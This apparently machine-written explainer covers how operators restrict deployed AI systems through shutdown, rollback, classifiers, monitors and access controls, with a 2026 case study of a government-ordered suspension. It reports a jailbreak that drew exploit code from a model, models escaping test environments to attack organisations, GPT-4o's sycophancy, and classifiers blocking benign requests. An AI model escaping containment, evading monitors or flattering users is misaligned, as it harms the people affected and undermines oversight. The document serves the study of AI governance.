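# How Finely to Restrict the Capabilities of a Deployed AI System

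## What can be restricted in a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is an AI model together with the software, rules and staff through which people use it. The model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph or code. Around the model, the operator (the company that runs the service) adds accounts, written instructions, automated checks and tools such as web search. With a hosted model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, all of this stays on the operator's servers. Users send requests and get answers, but they don't get a copy of the weights.

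Sometimes an operator learns after release that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a person grow a pathogen or break into a computer network. The operator can then switch the model off for everyone, return to an earlier version, bar some users, block some kinds of request, take away a tool, or retrain the model so that it loses the skill. These measures differ in granularity, or how narrowly they restrict use. A coarse restriction stops much more than the dangerous use, while a fine one targets particular users, requests or capabilities and leaves other use alone.

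Most of these measures act on the system around the model rather than its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released one underlying model as two products, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. It put Claude Fable 5 on general release with strong safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

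### The path of one request

When a user asks a hosted model to find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it, the request passes through several points before the user gets an answer, and the operator can put a restriction at any of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such path in detail. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

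The first thing an operator can restrict is the account. It can refuse the account service, or give it a status that changes how the system handles its requests. OpenAI sets a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that it judges to be higher risk, so that Astra declines most dual-use cyber work (work that serves attackers and defenders alike). Vetted defenders can join a trusted access programme with looser limits. The same question can therefore get three different answers, depending on whether the account is higher-risk, ordinary or vetted. Restrictions can also depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes sending users to a more protected version of ChatGPT if the company predicts that they are under 18 or cannot tell.

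Next, the operator places its own text, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's message. Changing this text needs no retraining. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives an example from computer use, where the model must ask the user before risky steps such as a payment. OpenAI keeps that rule in the system message partly so that it can change the rule quickly if a problem turns up. However, such a rule works only to the extent that the model follows it.

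A safety classifier, a separate automated system, then reads the request. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* lists three areas that the checks on Fable 5 blocked at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology and the life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. A flagged request is not always refused. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a fallback model, Opus 5, which has less biological ability.

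A request that gets through reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse some things. OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which check the model's internal numbers for suspicious patterns while it writes. If they detect one, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check assesses whether the content is harmful, then stops or resumes the answer.

An operator can also withhold a model's tools or limit what they reach, since a model that can run code or browse the web can do more damage than one that only writes. For Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions during tool use and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs while the agent acts, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

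Finally, an output classifier checks the answer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes one check on all text and images going into the image tool and another on the finished picture before the user sees it. Anthropic also distinguishes between these stages in its billing, charging differently for a request it blocks before Claude responds than for one it blocks midstream.

A user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts, so some misuse can't be detected from any single exchange. OpenAI therefore also reviews accounts whose activity passes set risk thresholds, and can add monitoring, tighten an account's limits or ban it. The account's new status then applies at the first check of its next request.

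Operators combine these layers because each one sometimes fails, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 give some idea of how often monitors fail. On a deliberately hard test set, they flagged 87.7% of high-risk biology prompts, 89.7% of high-risk biology outputs, and 94.8% overall. The corresponding figures for cybersecurity were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so the monitors missed about a fifth of the high-risk cases in that area.

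### Structured access and deployment corrections

Nearly all of these control points exist only because users never get a copy of the model. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured Access* and made the main case for it. At the time, AI researchers were debating which code and models to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane objected that a model is a tool as well as a file of information that anyone can copy, and that withholding information is a bad way to govern a tool. Users either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online could run the full chatbot, while everyone else could not generate any text with it.

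Structured access lets people use a model without giving them a copy of it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what, when, where and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Use controls can be built into the software or into the procedures around it. For example, to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Hosting the model also lets the developer revoke a capability that later proves unsafe.

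Critics often object that these restrictions concentrate power in developers. Shevlane accepts this concern but responds that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Governments can also target a particular model. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned the general idea into a toolkit for emergencies, when a model already in service proves dangerous. They sort the measures into five categories:

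- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. During an attack by unknown users, an operator could keep serving its approved customers and cut off everyone else.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, function calls, end users or applications. A cap on outputs per hour would slow down a disinformation campaign.
- Capability or feature restrictions weaken the model or screen what it produces. One example is a filter that removes viral genome sequences from outputs.
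- Use case restrictions rule out whole applications, such as self-driving cars, or limit the model's access to tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown runs from pulling the model off the market to destroying it. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it made things up.

An operator can combine these restrictions. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, external auditors on an approved list may fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and use its full range of capabilities, while other users can do neither. They also imagine an incident in which a company raises its hourly prompt limit and attackers use the additional prompts to run agents against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it months later, after identifying the attackers.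 Restrictions could trigger automatically where failures happen fast and wait for a person's decision where the case needs thought.

The list dates from 2023 and doesn't fully cover current practice. It has no separate entry for sending a flagged request to a weaker model. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, appears only in a remark under shutdown that the operator may have to pull older versions too if reverting might not solve the problem. The table below adds entries for both. Its speeds are approximate and measured from the decision to act, not from the discovery of the danger.

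| Measure | Scope | Speed | Reversibility | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Every use by every user | Immediate | Full, unless the operator destroys the weights | Operator; data-centre owner; government by order |
| Rollback | Everything the newer version added, good or bad | Fast if the old version is ready to run | Full | Operator |
| User restriction | Some or all use by chosen people | Immediate for known accounts, slower where identity needs checking | Full | Operator; application developer for its own users; government by order |
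| Frequency limit | Volume of use, whatever the purpose | Immediate | Full | Operator; application developer |
| System prompt rule | The behaviour that the rule names | Very fast | Full | Operator; application developer |
| Safety classifier, with refusal or fallback | Requests or outputs on one subject | Fast to switch on, weeks to refine | Full | Operator |
| Tool withdrawal | Every task that needs the tool | Immediate | Full | Operator; application developer |
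| Retraining or unlearning | One skill, for every user of that version | Slow, since it needs training and testing | Only by restoring the old weights | Whoever holds the weights |

### Five lines of granularity and two kinds of error

An operator can choose who a restriction applies to (one account, minors, everyone), what it covers (a request, a capability, a tool), how strict it is (a cap on prompts, or a weaker answer instead of no answer), where it applies (one country, or one product and not another) and how long it lasts (a paused conversation, a few months, permanently). Where a restriction applies is easy to forget. For example, the monitor for Astra covers tool use in ChatGPT and in one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, but not in another interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

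An operator can make two errors with any restriction. It can miss dangerous use, which lowers the restriction's coverage (the share of dangerous use it stops). It can also block or degrade legitimate use, which is collateral loss. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, found both errors in the filters on image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 refused a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, while a user could get around a filter on violent images by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

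A restriction can be fine in one respect and coarse in another. Banning one account affects a single user but removes every capability, so the person loses help with recipes and spreadsheets as well as exploits. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". It is even coarser when the account belongs to a business with thousands of customers, which is why OpenAI lets such businesses tag each request with an identifier for the end user, so that it can penalize one person.

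By contrast, Fable 5's biology block left most other subjects alone but stopped nearly everything within biology, for every general user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade. Anthropic chose this knowingly because, it said, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. By August it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology downgrades fell by about 85% in its tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Restricting by both subject and user can help here. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions using signals of an account's trustworthiness, along with better classifiers, to block fewer legitimate requests.

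Safeguards that block more dangerous requests often block more benign ones too. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards on. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Astra refused more of the dangerous requests, 82.9%, but allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones.

Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it as the product of two ratios:

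Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

Multiplied out, the formula gives the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (Their text defines targetedness as the inverse, but the formula fits the rest of their argument.) SecureBio's figures can illustrate this, assuming one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses and blocks that remove all the value or harm of whatever they catch. Astra's safeguards then break even if the average misuse does about 570 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good. For Sol, the threshold is about 150. If blocked requests instead fall back to a weaker model that still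 gives legitimate users 80% of the value and gives attackers nothing useful, Astra's threshold drops to about 110.

By this measure, Sol's safeguards are better targeted, even though they let through twice as large a share of the dangerous requests. The formula can therefore show that a restriction is worth having, but deciding how wide to make it requires a separate calculation. The formula's inputs are also hard to obtain, especially the number of misuses, because an operator cannot count the ones it missed.

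Anderljung and Hazell generally expect restrictions on capabilities to be blunt, because they act long before any harm and with little context. A question about how best to hack a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Anderljung and Hazell would often rather limit the damage or punish the culprit afterwards. They make an exception where later measures do not work well enough, where the potential harm is very large, or where the restriction barely affects legitimate use. They suggest making filters more precise by looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs, since a steady run of odd requests is more telling than a single one.

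### The limit set by open weights

All of these restrictions require an operator who controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their toolkit because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable there. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes which safeguards fail once someone has. Input and output filters are trivial to switch off. Fine-tuning can undo trained refusals, and people have already shared thousands of text models altered for that purpose. Nobody can monitor use centrally or recall the copies.

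Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosted and open-weight models. When an update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, by Casper and colleagues' count, people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The *gpt-oss model card* had warned that after release OpenAI could neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

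Some control remains after a model's weights are released. The developer can stop distributing the file, which makes it harder to find. A company that runs the model as a service can check accounts and filter requests for its own customers, though OpenAI warns in its model card that such companies may need to rebuild these protections themselves. A determined attacker can avoid these controls by running a private copy.

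This limit also affects hosted models. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, an operator that restricts a dangerous capability today may have only months before someone else releases an open-weight model with a similar capability.

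## What happens when a model is switched off for everyone?

An operator shuts down a hosted model by stopping its servers from answering requests for it, for every user and every topic. This is the coarsest restriction an operator can apply, and one of the fastest, because nobody first has to work out which users or requests are dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them, to comply with a US government order that covered only some of their users.

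### Closing the endpoints

Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an address on the operator's servers that accepts requests. Each request includes the name of a model. To switch one model off, the operator sets the endpoint to return an error for that name and removes the model from the menus of its own apps. Requests for other models still go through. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers could still use its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The weights can stay in storage, so the operator can reverse the shutdown by accepting the name again.

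A large developer usually has several sets of endpoints, and a complete shutdown has to close all of them. Anthropic's models, for example, are also resold by Amazon, Google and Microsoft through their cloud services. Having separate services can also slow a model's return. On 30 June Anthropic said it would restore access the next day on four of its own services (its developer platform, the Claude app, Claude Code and Claude Cowork), but for the three clouds it promised only to restore access as quickly as possible.

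A shutdown breaks the parts of other companies' products that depend on the model. If a company can simply name a different model in its code, the repair may take minutes, although the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. If the product needs an ability that only the missing model had, the company has no replacement. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software teams to record the loss of a model as a separate project risk, to make the model a configuration setting in their code, and to rehearse switching once with a second supplier or a self-hosted model.

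Tasks in progress are harder to deal with. A person chatting with a model loses at most one answer. An agent, which makes many requests in a row to complete a long task, stops at whatever step it has reached and may leave a program with half its files rewritten. An operator could refuse new tasks and let running ones finish. This protects legitimate work, but it also lets dangerous tasks finish, and there may be no time to do it if the order to switch off the model takes effect immediately.

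Closing customers' endpoints also leaves the company's internal copies running. Developers use their newest models for research, programming and testing, often before release. Cutting off customers would not have prevented two incidents that began during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

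Stopping internal use therefore takes a separate procedure. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure, which relies on people. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm. If they can't, they pause the activity. This default is cautious, but an agent can do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI is building monitors with graded responses and wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human action.

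### What a shutdown leaves untouched

A shutdown does not affect what the model has already produced. An attacker who obtained working exploit code on Thursday still has it after the model goes offline on Friday. The shutdown also does not affect copies of the weights outside the operator's control, whether someone stole them or the developer published them.

Shutting down a model stops it from answering any dangerous request, but an attacker can take the same request to another model. The amount of danger that a shutdown removes therefore depends on how far the model was ahead of the alternatives. The shutdown removes nearly all of the danger if no other model can do the dangerous thing, but very little if a dozen others can. In that second case, legitimate users still lose everything that the model did better than its rivals.

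The operator also loses the ability to watch what attackers try. With Fable 5, Anthropic had begun requiring 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy did it some harm with customers. After a shutdown, the operator still has its existing records but collects no new ones.

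### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, but limited Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting it to do what its safeguards should prevent. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

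At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain a licence before exporting or re-exporting its Mythos and Fable models, or transferring them within the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees of Anthropic. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

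The company's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic and the government reviewed Amazon's evidence, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick sent his second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), after Anthropic had addressed the risks that led to the first.

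On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely. The statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* refers to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-law term for the risk that a product will reach users, or be put to uses, that the licence rules are meant to prevent. Fable 5 had been in service for three days before it was switched off, and it returned on 1 July after almost three weeks.

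When users regained access, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than before. Many Glasswing partners, including those outside the United States, were still waiting for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government.

### How a ban on some users became a ban on all

The order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign national inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), so an American in Ohio could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it was not a general shutdown order.

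Anthropic, however, said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online service can usually estimate a user's location from their network address, and a payment card shows the country of the bank that issued it, but neither reveals citizenship. Anthropic could have cut off most users abroad by blocking foreign network addresses. But it would still have served, for example, a French student in Boston, and each answer to such a user would have risked breaking the order.

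This gap was decisive because the order also took effect at once and, as Anthropic understood it, made no allowance for mistakes. Anthropic had no time to collect passports or other documents. An operator that may let through one wrong user in a hundred can use rough signals such as location or a signed declaration. Anthropic believed it was allowed to let through none, so it had to exclude everyone whose status it could not prove, which on 12 June was every user.

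In practice, a restriction can therefore be only as fine as the operator's ability to tell whom it covers. Identity checks and trusted access programmes can provide that ability, but the operator has to build them in advance. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, published within days by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

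The order in which the models came back fits this explanation. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was the more dangerous product, yet some of its users regained access four days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. Mythos 5 had a short list of institutional users from which the government could approve organisations, while Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The list was probably not the only reason some Mythos 5 users regained access first, since officials also had an interest in getting defenders back to work.

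### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. (Anthropic's account is that the jailbreak worked on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards.)

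Officials also complained about Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes their view that the company did not take a request to fix the problem seriously enough and could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. They claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

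Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Asked about Jassy's reported role, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global reported. Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order, though it is unclear what they had concluded by 12 June.

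These reasons call for different restrictions. If the worry is foreign intelligence services, restricting by nationality makes some sense, though a spy could borrow an American's account. But a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept full access if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written. The remedy for a jailbreak is to block the requests it lets through, as the new classifier did.

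### Anthropic's objection and the tests of weaker models

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful tasks.

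Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it objected to the procedure and wanted a process set out in statute that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

During the suspension the company tested whether the jailbreak had exposed anything special. It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to less capable models:

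- Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were among many that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5.
- Every model tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. The eight models included Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest in Anthropic's range.

The results suggest that the suspension kept almost nothing from an attacker who wanted what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale throughout, and an order to Anthropic could not affect GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But Anthropic, which had a great deal at stake, chose and ran the tests, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Officials may have worried that someone could extend the same trick to reach the rest of Mythos's abilities, and tests on those few vulnerabilities cannot rule that out. Better evidence is that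 testers had found no universal jailbreak by 30 June, although this also comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic also changed its description of the finding somewhat. On 12 June it mentioned only minor, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June it was also describing the exploit code, which sounds more serious even if eight other models could write it.

### The reaction of security professionals

SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported that within days, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter was addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security firm Sophos, said publicly that he had signed, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

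The signatories did not dispute that the models could find vulnerabilities and write working exploits. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they argued that other models could do so too, and that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. These two points are in some tension, because if other models are just as good, defenders can switch to them and lose little. The argument works best if attackers need only modest help, which they can get anywhere, while defenders who must check large amounts of code benefit from the strongest model available. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model would support this version of the argument, but it also gives officials a reason to worry about who uses it.

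Some observers suspected a political motive. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told followers that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, which in his view had made the government's case by advertising Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Kahn reports both reactions and Girnus's reminder that US attempts to control exports of encryption software in the 1990s mostly failed.

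### What a legal order can specify

Lutnick's letter specified the models, the people and the places, but left Anthropic to work out how to comply. Such an order is easy to write because officials don't need to understand the operator's systems, but without that understanding they may not foresee how much the operator will have to switch off. A government could instead order a particular measure, such as blocking one kind of request or disconnecting one tool. The result would be more predictable, but officials would need to know which measure works, and they may not know that a few days after a launch.

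The letter's legal form also shaped its effects. It was an "is informed" notice under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting sensitive goods and technology. The government uses such a notice to tell one company privately that it needs a licence the published rules would not otherwise require. No public procedure preceded the letter, and outsiders could not read its terms until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

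Harvard Law Review raises the more basic question of whether an AI company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. The user receives text, while the model stays on the company's servers. If a reply doesn't count as an export, the rules would still cover sending the weights abroad but might not cover ordinary use of a hosted model. Mayer Brown calls the government's use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June without settling whether a reply counts as an export.

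California's legislature had earlier tried to regulate shutdown differently. Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model itself and any derivatives under the developer's control. The definition did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider how a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

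Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. The bill's shutdown requirement would probably have changed little in June 2026, because Anthropic could already stop both models within hours. It had no way to stop them for foreign users alone.

### The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

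The European Union has written a power over models in service into its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the official text. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model do any of the following:

- take measures to comply with its basic duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU;
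- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores what the Act calls a "request" can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard before the Commission imposes the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

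Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue, where the provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. This gives both sides a chance to find a measure narrower than a recall. Anthropic had no such opportunity on 12 June, although its talks with the Commerce Department over the next two weeks served much the same purpose while the models were offline.

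The difference between withdrawal and recall comes from product law. For AI systems, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling one that customers already have. It does not define the terms separately for models. The distinction hardly matters for a hosted model, since closing the endpoints does both, but an open-weight model can only be withdrawn because nobody can get back or disable the copies people already have.

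Restriction is the most fine-grained of the three options. Cornelißen notes that it could mean only certain versions or features are unavailable in the EU. The power applies to supply on the EU market, so an operator could comply largely by limiting access based on users' location, which it can estimate much more easily than their nationality.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It says it prefers to start with informal compliance talks and may use formal powers if those are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the summer's escapes from test environments, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary".

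In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their incidents. On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and had taken no further step against either company. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

It is uncertain whether the power to restrict or recall a model would apply to those incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the companies were running tests when their models escaped. But the Commission maintains that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, interviewed for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), said that experts had reached no clear consensus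 on how the powers apply to unreleased models. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when something goes on the market.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that market restriction was among the strongest tools in the Act, but that a provider could respond by saying it had shut down one model and was now using another. He wanted regulators to clarify which safety measures they could require, and suggested these might include cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

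## What does a return to an earlier version undo?

If an update introduces a danger, the operator can keep serving users by restoring the previous version, which is called a rollback. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users. A rollback undoes every change the operator made after the restored version, including changes unrelated to the fault.

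### From staged release to restored version

The operator has to prepare for a return to an earlier version before releasing the new one. A deployed version consists of the weights, system prompt, classifiers, tool settings and the software that runs them. The operator stores a copy of each and records which ones ran together, because a prompt written for the new model may work badly with the old one.

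The next step is a staged release, in which the operator sends a small share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, compares the results, and raises the new version's share if they look good. In its small-scale tests, OpenAI compares users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their usage patterns, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

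An operator can also stage a release by choosing the first users. 9to5Mac reported that in September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first because of its cyber capability. Starting with a chosen group keeps a known danger away from most people, though a random sample of users is better for finding unexpected faults.

If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing an example, so the operator has to keep watching for rare faults after full release. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company rolled back an update to o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had intended the update to improve the length of answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

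An operator rolls back by sending requests to the old version again. This can take minutes if enough servers still have that version loaded. Otherwise the operator has to load it and move traffic gradually to avoid an outage. The operator then checks that the fault is gone and that every service is running the restored version. The GPT-4o rollback took about 24 hours, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported that OpenAI finished it for free users before paying ones.

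### Rolling back one part of the system

An operator can often restore one part of the bundle and leave the rest alone:

- Restoring old weights can change any answer the model gives, on any subject.
- Restoring an old system prompt changes only the behaviour that the text influenced, and needs no new weights on the servers.
- Restoring an old classifier brings back its gaps as well as its tolerance. Going back to the classifier that Fable 5 had before its suspension would have spared programmers some false positives, but it would also have reopened the jailbreak.
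- Restoring an old tool configuration returns the model's earlier permissions, such as which files it may edit. It helps if the danger came from wider access rather than from the model's skill.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* documents rollbacks of this narrower kind in spring 2026. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, was getting worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

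- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released code to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic repaired the code on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

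The rollbacks were simple, but finding the causes took weeks. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic has since promised more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. These were quality problems, but a dangerous change could stay hidden in the same way.

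### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave its first explanation on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one three days later. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The problem came from training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

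The tests before launch missed this. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

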